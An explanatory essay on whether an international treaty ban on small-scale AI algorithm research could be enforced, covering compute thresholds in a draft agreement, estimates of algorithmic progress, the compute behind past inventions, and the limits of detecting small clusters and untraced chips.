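# Can a Ban on Small-Scale AI Algorithm Research Be Enforced?

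## What would the ban forbid, and what would enforcing it mean?

A ban on AI algorithm research would forbid work on new methods that make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. It is usually part of a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work) until somebody knows how to build it safely. Such agreements would also limit hardware, which inspectors can check by counting chips and visiting data centres. Research is harder to police because a few people with a few chips can do a good deal of it, and the result may be a page of code.

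The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to AI progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is computing power, counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data. The compute used in the biggest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Data is the material the model learns from, and a model learns more per operation when its data is cleaner or better chosen. Algorithms are the procedures used to build and train the model, including its internal design and the rule that adjusts its parameters during training.

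The NanoGPT speedrun, a hobbyist contest, shows what an algorithmic improvement is. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes how contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in predicting text in the least time, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since the target and the chips stay the same, a faster time has to come from a better method. A contestant who halves the time has halved the compute needed to reach that level of performance.

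Researchers express the same idea as "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute actually used. Doubling a method's efficiency therefore raises effective compute as much as adding a second data centre of the same size. This is a problem for a treaty that counts data centres, because the count would not include the efficiency gain.

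### The hardware limits and how they weaken

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such a treaty. All four drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly less than developers were using for models near the state of the art in mid-2025; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it in advance, show inspectors the code and data, get written approval, and use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

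The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that is open to inspection. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The largest known data centre, by Epoch AI's count, holds 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

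Scher and colleagues calculate that a training run on an unsupervised cluster of 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The limit on unsupervised clusters therefore makes banned runs very slow, but this protects people only while dangerous models take a lot of compute to train.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts this to a yearly reduction of about 2.7-fold, which Scher and colleagues round to threefold.

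If the compute needed to train a model falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in five years. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty starts would then take about 4 × 10^21, which is below both the ban and the reporting threshold, and 16 H100s could train it in three days. To keep the original level of protection, governments would have to shrink the permitted cluster at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about a fifteenth of one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by year five most home computers would exceed the limit and inspectors would have to look for them.

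The answer depends heavily on the rate, and newer estimates of it disagree. Tadepalli pooled four estimates in October 2026 and got about 2.5-fold a year, though half the weight in that pool rests on the cost of running models rather than training them. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold for training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over five years | What a 10^24 FLOP model would then cost | Time on 16 H100s |
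|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end, Epoch AI) | 32× | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 23 days |
| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | about 100× | 10^22 FLOP | 7 days |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 243× | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 days |
| 10× (best guess, Epoch AI) | 100,000× | 10^19 FLOP | 10 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, and some estimates are even higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. If that rate continued for five years, 16 chips would finish in under a tenth of a second. This extrapolation is not a forecast. The direct estimates rest on very few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports values from 2× to 400×, with a median near 10×, and describes its method as quite unreliable.

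A more serious objection to this calculation is that all these rates come from years when compute was growing fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. On this account, much of the progress came from using one invention in larger runs rather than from a stream of new ones. A treaty that froze the size of runs would end that source of progress. By Tadepalli's reading of the same research, the gains that do not depend on scale came to only 2.6-fold over eleven years, about 9% a year. At that pace, algorithmic progress would weaken the 10^24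 limit by a factor of about 1.5 in five years, instead of 243.

That argument is probably too optimistic. A scale-dependent method invented during the treaty would still yield gains at 10^24 FLOP, which is a large run. The experiments behind the argument stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the rest is extrapolation. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data, which could continue to improve even if compute stopped growing. So a fixed limit does weaken over time, but nobody has measured how fast this happens when compute is held constant, and the urgency of a research ban depends on that rate.

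The drafters have two further reasons for wanting a research ban, and neither depends on the average rate of algorithmic progress. First, progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once, and a jump like that might give regulators little warning. Second, there may also be ways of building AI, outside the current approach, that need far less compute, and a limit on chips would do little to restrict them.

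### What the research ban asks of states

Article VIII of the draft covers improvements to training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It also covers methods for spreading training across multiple sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Data curation and generation count as methods, but clever prompting of a finished model does not. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not advance general capability.

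A technical body sorts the covered work into a Controlled class, which states monitor, and a Banned class, which they must prohibit and prevent on their territory. States also must not fund, host, teach or publish banned work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the draft's first author, uses "restricted research" only for the Banned class, a more convenient usage.

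The ban could also be broader. *Article VIII*, a version of the treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers any improvement in capability or efficiency, without the qualifiers "significantly" or "dramatically", and all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. Broader wording would bind more people, including more whose work doesn't need a data centre.

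Under Article IX, each state sets up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, so that they know which research is banned, and imposes penalties heavy enough to deter violations. The agency also runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, which is sensible because somebody doing permitted work may stumble on a forbidden result. The draft suggests that states check on one another through interviews, tracking of researchers' employment, and auditors inside high-risk organisations. The version of Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* adds tracking of researchers' whereabouts.

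The research ban matters more than it may seem to. Article V leaves clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer outside the declared facilities, provided the owners do not link them into a larger cluster or use them for prohibited training. A team with eight H100s that keeps each run under 10^22 FLOP therefore breaks no hardware rule, whatever it is researching, and only the research ban applies to it. Yet if such a team found a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the two-year run on 16 chips would take about a week. The chip limit will keep its value only if the research ban works on the small clusters that the limit exempts.

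The drafters, Scher and colleagues, write that a determined intelligence service would probably notice large efforts, but they acknowledge that smaller ones "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Scher says more bluntly that clusters of around eight H100s are small enough to be effectively undetectable.

### Who would break it, and what would count as stopping them

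Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a secret project with good security and perhaps hidden data centres. Inspectors may not suspect that the project exists. The second is an established AI organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is highly skilled, well known and generally law-abiding. The third is rogue academics and other researchers with little money, possibly driven by ideology. Scher expects them to progress slowly or through a wholly new approach, if at all.

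Inspectors know where to find OpenAI, but they have to work out what research it is doing. They would first have to discover that a secret state project or a rogue academic's work exists. All three can do small-compute research, meaning work that fits on roughly one server or less. A state could do it with five good people in an office, without a hidden data centre.

Whether a ban on small-scale algorithm research is enforceable depends on what enforcement is expected to achieve. Suppose three researchers with eight H100s find a training method that halves the compute a model needs.

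The authorities might detect secret research, meaning that they know or strongly suspect it is going on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and finds that detection supports an agreement only while the injured side still has time to respond. In one worked example, a country that secretly resumes development at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. A country that resumes two years later needs less than six, because both sides have kept accumulating chips. The payoffs are assumed and the dates are illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to a ban on algorithm research. The problem is probably worse there, since a secret gain in efficiency would shorten the time to catch up, just as extra chips do.

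A violation must also be proved. A domestic court needs evidence against named people, and a rival government needs enough evidence to justify sanctions. The rival government may have trouble getting it. Under the draft, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site requires consensus on an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so an inspection prompted by suspicion of either country needs that country's consent. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that even a government with no secret programme must convince others that it has none, and may not want inspectors near its classified research.

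Deterrence can work without catching these three, as long as most people like them never start, because the work is illegal, unfunded, unpublishable and bad for a career. A state could deter its own citizens this way and still be unable to show a rival that it has no secret project.

Finally, the authorities might contain the method, so that it stays with the three who found it or at least never gets used at scale. The draft's list of approved techniques serves this purpose, because inspectors who read the code for a large training run could spot a method that isn't on it. Containment matters more for ideas than for hardware because police can confiscate a chip, while Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

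People who favour a ban despite the gaps rely mostly on deterrence. "Most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens," Scher and colleagues write, and they would begin with funding and publication, where governments already have some control. Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but labels the guess speculative. Even a ban that some researchers evaded could make the 10^24 limit last much longer. If it slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.3-fold (a figure invented for illustration), the limit would take more than 17 years to weaken by a factor of 100, instead of just over four.

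Sceptics argue that governments cannot enforce a ban on research they cannot detect. Such a ban would stop only those who obey the law, while less scrupulous groups, quite possibly including a rival state, continued the research without the complying countries ever knowing. Treaty-makers followed this reasoning in 1963, when they left underground nuclear explosions out of the test ban because those were hard to detect, a precedent that Scher and colleagues themselves mention. A research ban also does harm even when it fails, because people abandon permitted work out of caution and scientists are put under surveillance.

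Much of the disagreement is about how algorithmic progress happens. If it is the sum of many small contributions, stopping nine researchers in ten removes most of the danger, even if the tenth is never caught. If it comes mainly from rare jumps that a handful of people can make, one undetected team may be enough to defeat the ban. The finding that two changes account for most of the gain since 2017 supports the sceptics. But both changes helped mainly in large training runs, and a team with eight chips would have to get its discovery used on a large cluster before it was worth much.

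## How much computing power does a new algorithm take to discover?

The most direct evidence is Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogues 36 inventions behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their developers published long accounts of how they built them. Barnett covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He included an invention only if the developers had used it in these models or their direct predecessors, or had cited it as the inspiration for something they used.

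For each invention, Barnett estimated the total FLOP behind the results in the original paper. He calculated and added up the training compute of every model in the paper, including versions the inventors trained with one component removed to see what it contributed. He also calculated the capacity of the inventors' hardware from the number and type of their chips.

About half of the 36 algorithms could have been discovered even if no researcher could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. A cap of eight H100 GPUs would also have allowed about half. Scher puts the halfway point at around 10^21 FLOP.

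An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a realistic training program gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, eight H100s reach 10^21 FLOP in 3.6 days. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all its models together, which would take the same eight chips three and a half hours. It used one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip, and that machine had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

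| Invention | What it does | FLOP used in the paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits words into common fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does a central step of the Transformer with less memory traffic | 6 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| Grouped-query attention (2023) | Saves memory when the model runs | 2 × 10^21 | 7 days |
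| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divides compute between model size and data | 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Shrinks the model's working memory | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains the model to predict several steps ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4 years |

Nine of the 36 algorithms took a negligible number of operations to discover. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so the inventors knew the model would come out the same and did not have to train one to check this. Several still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s, and PTD-P, a method for splitting up large training runs, took about 480. Only 12 of the 36 stay within both 10^21 FLOP and eight H100s, including one text-splitting tool whose hardware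 Barnett could not establish.

A third is a fairer estimate than half for the share of the inventions that one server could have produced in a few days. But a team could also run the server for longer. Eight H100s deliver about 10^23 FLOP in a year, and all but seven of the inventions each took less than that in total.

### Rising costs and missing costs

Among inventions that took a meaningful number of operations, the FLOP used rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the capacity of the hardware used rose 2.14-fold. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. All eight of the 2024 inventions on the list used more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10^22. If these trends held until 2028, the median invention would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP.

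An invention in 2028 may need less compute than that, because seven of the eight inventions from 2024 came from company researchers, who had large clusters and little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, drop unpromising ones sooner and look for a different kind of idea. He concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

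Other gaps in the data make research appear to need less computing power than it does. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the inventors' final papers, which leaves out failures and later work by other people showing that the inventions still worked in bigger models. He could find hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 inventions, and ten of the 13 without them used more than 10^22 FLOP, so the estimate that half were possible on eight H100s is probably too high. The catalogue also omits the unpublished methods of closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often work at the largest scale.

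Failed ideas could add a great deal to the computing power needed. In Patel's *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer* (2025), an interview with two senior Google researchers, Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, says that a brilliant idea which seems certain to work has about a 2% chance of working. His figure is a remark and not a measurement, but if it is right, a team must try an average of 50 ideas to find a good one. If each trial uses as much computing power as the Transformer paper did, eight H100s can run all 50 in a week. If each takes 10^21 FLOP, they need six months, which is slow but still possible for a small group.

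### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Some methods cut the compute a model needs by the same factor in small and large runs. Others, such as the Transformer, are scale-dependent, meaning the factor changes with the size of the run. In the cases that matter here, it grows as runs get larger.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Its researchers used very small Transformers, of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, the largest about a fiftieth the size of GPT-2. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the modern components improved efficiency less than twofold. Together, the changes, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient,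 whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7. Even with published estimates added for improvements the researchers did not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

They then compared how the designs improved as they grew, and extended the curves to the size of a 2023 training run, about 10^22 FLOP. This gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the fair way to compare their shares is by their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the reconstructed gain.

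The exact share depends on the extrapolation and on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM, which few people have tried to scale. The two changes still accounted for most of the improvement when the researchers varied the measured difference between the curves by 25% in either direction.

Eight P100s were enough to discover the Transformer, even though its benefit comes mainly in large runs, because the benefit was also obvious in a small test. By the same estimates, the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. Its inventors could tell that they had a better design without knowing how much its advantage would grow with scale.

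Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, overlooks this possibility. He divides improvements into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. He puts the Transformer in the second group, which he credits with perhaps 99% of the historical gain. In his team's tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements from the first group gave a combined 3.5-fold gain. Josephson is probably right that the largest gains went to people with large clusters, but that doesn't mean only they could have found the methods.

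His better example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers published it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which were not short of memory, so it looked unimportant until models grew. Researchers needed large models to recognise its value but not to invent it, so a small secret team might have thrown it away.

Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. An influential 2020 study, based partly on small models, led developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. As a result, they undertrained their models for two years. The correction, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, took more than 10^23 FLOP of experiments. Other researchers later traced the error to details that mostly affect small models, such as whether to count certain parameters, so a careful team might have found the correction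 with much less compute.

### Does a shortage of compute hold research back?

Economists have asked whether researchers and compute can substitute for each other. The question arose from forecasts about AI systems doing research, but it applies equally to a few people with one server. If talent can replace compute, a very good team can make up for a lack of chips by choosing experiments well, but otherwise a limit on chips also limits research.

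Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, written σ, from the equation

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant.

When wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab uses σ% more compute per employee. If σ is above 1, compute and employees replace each other easily. If σ is 0, the lab needs them in fixed proportions, so extra employees without extra compute add nothing.

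The equation gave σ = 2.58, which suggests that talent can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments grew more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that talent cannot replace compute.

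The data cannot show which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the results if it were the same every year, because the constant term would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

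In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes the strongest case that compute is not a hard limit. He points out that although researchers need experiments, each gain in efficiency lets them run more on the same chips. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments of that size were possible, yet progress did not slow. This counts against the objection that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. Davidson also thinks researchers have several routes to better AI and need only one that doesn't require compute-heavy experiments.

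Josephson answers that "small" has changed its meaning. A modest experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far fewer than a full training run needs but far more than the 16 that the draft treaty leaves unsupervised. Davidson's observation about the past decade therefore shows that labs don't need full-size experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about what a team with eight chips can do.

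DeepSeek comes closest to a natural test, because American export controls kept it short of the best chips. It trained V3 with about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and invented several new methods in the process. But even that much computing would be an enormous violation of the treaty, since eight chips would take 40 years to supply it.

Practitioners worry more specifically that small experiments mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI cites his remark as evidence for a compute bottleneck.

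*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) attributes much of the trouble to careless tuning. Every training run has settings that the researcher must choose, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. Among randomly chosen settings, 28% came close to the best possible result at 134 million parameters, but only 8% did at 4 million. The team found no reliable relationship between model size and performance when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. The relationship emerged at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. A model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, so eight chips could try all 256 combinations in a day and a half.

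The team then took up a dispute about where to put the normalisation layers in a Transformer, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle it. Using models of up to 134 million parameters, the team reached the accepted answer with about as much computing power as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. At the common ratio of 20 text fragments of training data per parameter, that is roughly two days on eight H100s.

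They did know the answer in advance, and their results show that a team without that knowledge could easily have gone wrong. When they extended the curves to larger models, the accepted design stayed ahead under one reasonable assumption about the lowest error each design could reach, but fell behind under another. Lourie and colleagues found that small-scale results held up well over about a tenfold increase in size and became unreliable beyond that. Their work makes small experiments more useful to a secret team than sceptics had thought, but the team would still need larger ones.

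We therefore still don't know how much a compute shortage slows research. Tadepalli's October 2026 model leaves out experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill, in an essay for Epoch AI, say that the data behind the whole debate is weaker than most people realise and that experiments would do the most to improve it. The obvious experiment is to give researchers less compute and see what they still discover.

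### Work that may need less

Post-training is what developers do to a model after pretraining, such as teaching it to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Barnett left it out, which is now a large omission. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single post-training invention usually gives the same gain as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, and that early reasoning models gave a gain equal to about a tenfold increase on some tests.

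In post-training research, unlike pretraining, a small team can download a large open-weight model that someone else has paid to pretrain and experiment on that. Access to a large model matters because, as Epoch AI notes, reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2 and became valuable only with much larger ones. Josephson says that post-training research often uses smaller models but many experiments. Barnett expects the costs to be lower than in pretraining but warns that this may not last, because developers are spending more and more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. For now, post-training is probably the area in which a team with one server can accomplish the most, though nobody has compiled a catalogue like Barnett's to confirm it.

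Research on training data can also begin with little computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models using combinations of published training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on simple questions. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better methods improved it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which takes eight H100s less than an hour.

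Researchers can't easily tell whether the gain will hold in a bigger model. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from nearly everything. They also think better methods were valuable mainly because they prevented breakdowns in training and so made large runs possible, a benefit no small test would measure. Lourie and colleagues exclude data research from their optimistic conclusions because the error in predicting text is not comparable between models trained on different text.

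All the figures above come from deep learning, the family of methods that trains large neural networks, and there is no comparable record for other approaches. If someone found a way to build powerful AI with a thousandth of the compute, they could test it at full size on a few chips and would never need a large cluster. This is the worst case for a ban, and no published evidence makes it look likely or rules it out. The limited evidence on small-scale methods is mildly reassuring. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at perhaps 20-fold in runs of 10^16 FLOP, which is less than chips improved over a similar period, even though thousands of people were free to work on the problem. But that estimate also covers only neural networks, so it is weak evidence about a different approach.

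### From a first result to a large model

Dean told Patel that researchers at Google test ideas at small scale, try the ones that work at medium scale, move those that still work into larger experiments, and combine the best in the recipe for a new model. He recommends starting with a problem a thousandth of the full size. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a run a thousandth of that size would take 3 × 10^21, or 11 days on eight H100s. A hundredth would take three and a half months, a tenth three years, and the full run 30 years.

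A small team can easily run one test at a thousandth of full size. But Dean was talking about testing 100,000 ideas that way, which would take the same eight chips 3,000 years. A small team therefore has to guess which few ideas to test, while a large lab can run enough tests to make up for bad guesses. The dispute over talent and compute matters most for enforcement here, because a team with better judgement is less limited by its shortage of chips.

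Thinking of a method and showing that it works in a small model is small-compute research, and will often remain so even if the typical published paper uses far more compute. Searching through thousands of candidates and scaling a method up both take more. To test whether its method works at a hundredth of the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a team needs a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's reporting threshold. Finishing that run in two weeks rather than three and a half months takes about 60 H100s, nearly four times what the treaty lets anyone keep outside a declared facility. Shazeer adds that automating the search for ideas would not speed up experiments at the largest scale. Scher finds the need for larger runs somewhat reassuring, because researchers who use more compute are easier to detect.

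The need for a large training run after a discovery is less of a safeguard in post-training research. A team that improves an open-weight model on its own server may have a more capable system when the experiment ends, without a further large run.

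## Would the computers give the researchers away?

Inspectors could discover a small team by finding its undeclared chips or by noticing forbidden work on chips they already monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a chip limit into three jobs: preventing people from using monitored chips to break the agreement, bringing every newly made chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, reviewed eight published proposals and asked how small a facility could get before the proposed measures stopped working.

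The eight proposals judge that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones both remain feasible when facilities are small. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored facility is doing, they can cut its power. New AI chips depend on a handful of firms: TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could track each chip from the factory or halt production. Hidden chips are the weak point because smaller facilities leave fewer signs, and the proposals discuss these chips less than those already under monitoring.

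### How small a site can inspectors find?

A very large AI data centre is hard to hide. Its chips turn electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually sits outdoors. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates one Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts (MW), based on satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the site's cooling equipment.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW, enough to need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual from above. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre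 container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show that electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller.

| Size of site | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Other sites that draw as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
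| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of US businesses |

The best direct test they report is of a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program caught every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, but the misses fit the explanation about cooling. The catch rate also doesn't measure how many other buildings the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country.

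Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests only on that one analysis, which shows that sites of this size can be detected but not that smaller ones can't be. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than those in open research. But the figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If operators deliberately conceal their sites, the pair cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 H100-equivalents or even 100,000, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also set aside legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't discuss what governments would do after finding a violation.

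Their smallest case, a facility with 100 chips, is still more than 12 times the size of a server with eight H100s. At the same rate of about a kilowatt per chip, that server draws 8 kW, roughly what an electric car takes from a home charger. Scher, who called such clusters effectively undetectable, wrote that he knew of no mechanism that could reliably find them all, but he had not analysed the question. Koopmanschap and Barten's numbers provide much of the missing analysis, because if a facility with 100 chips has no distinctive cooling or power draw, one with eight won't either.

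Other sensors add little. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a city. Signals intelligence is also of limited use, because the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips on the internal network, or stays inside the machine if the run uses a single server.

Finding the computers would not prove a violation, because the draft treaty allows eight H100s in an office. An inspector would also need to know what the owners were doing with them.

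### What records of chips can add

Inspectors might use sales records to find chips like those eight in places that satellites cannot pick out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a public database that estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use its world total of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.4 million to a mixed group of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

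A million chips would make 125,000 clusters of eight, very few of which would be secret laboratories. Epoch AI expects small cloud companies to be the largest group of unlisted owners, followed by government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. But a government would have to account for all 125,000 clusters to show that none were being used for forbidden research.

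The records are also too coarse for such a search. In April 2026, a correction removed about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle chips that the database had counted a second time among the unlisted owners. That error was about as large as the whole stock that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced. Epoch AI describes the correction as around 5% of the total, so the total of 20.2 million is probably in H100-equivalents too.

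Tracing a chip to its owner doesn't reveal where the chip is or who uses it. The database lists the chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had matched about 15% of the world total to particular buildings, although that project looked only for large sites.

The search also gets bigger the longer governments wait, because even if they tracked every new chip from the day a treaty began, inspectors would still have to find those sold earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it builds for Google, twice the estimated untraced stock.

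American export controls offer some evidence of how reliable sales records are when people cheat. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000. The rest depends on an assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling, and the model includes rates from 10% to 80%.

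The cases on Epoch AI's list suggest that investigators mostly catch large schemes. Two of the alleged diversions account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed computing power, while the smallest cases involve a merchant with 60 chips and a student with six. One broker's order for about 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia. An order for eight chips would be much less likely to trigger one.

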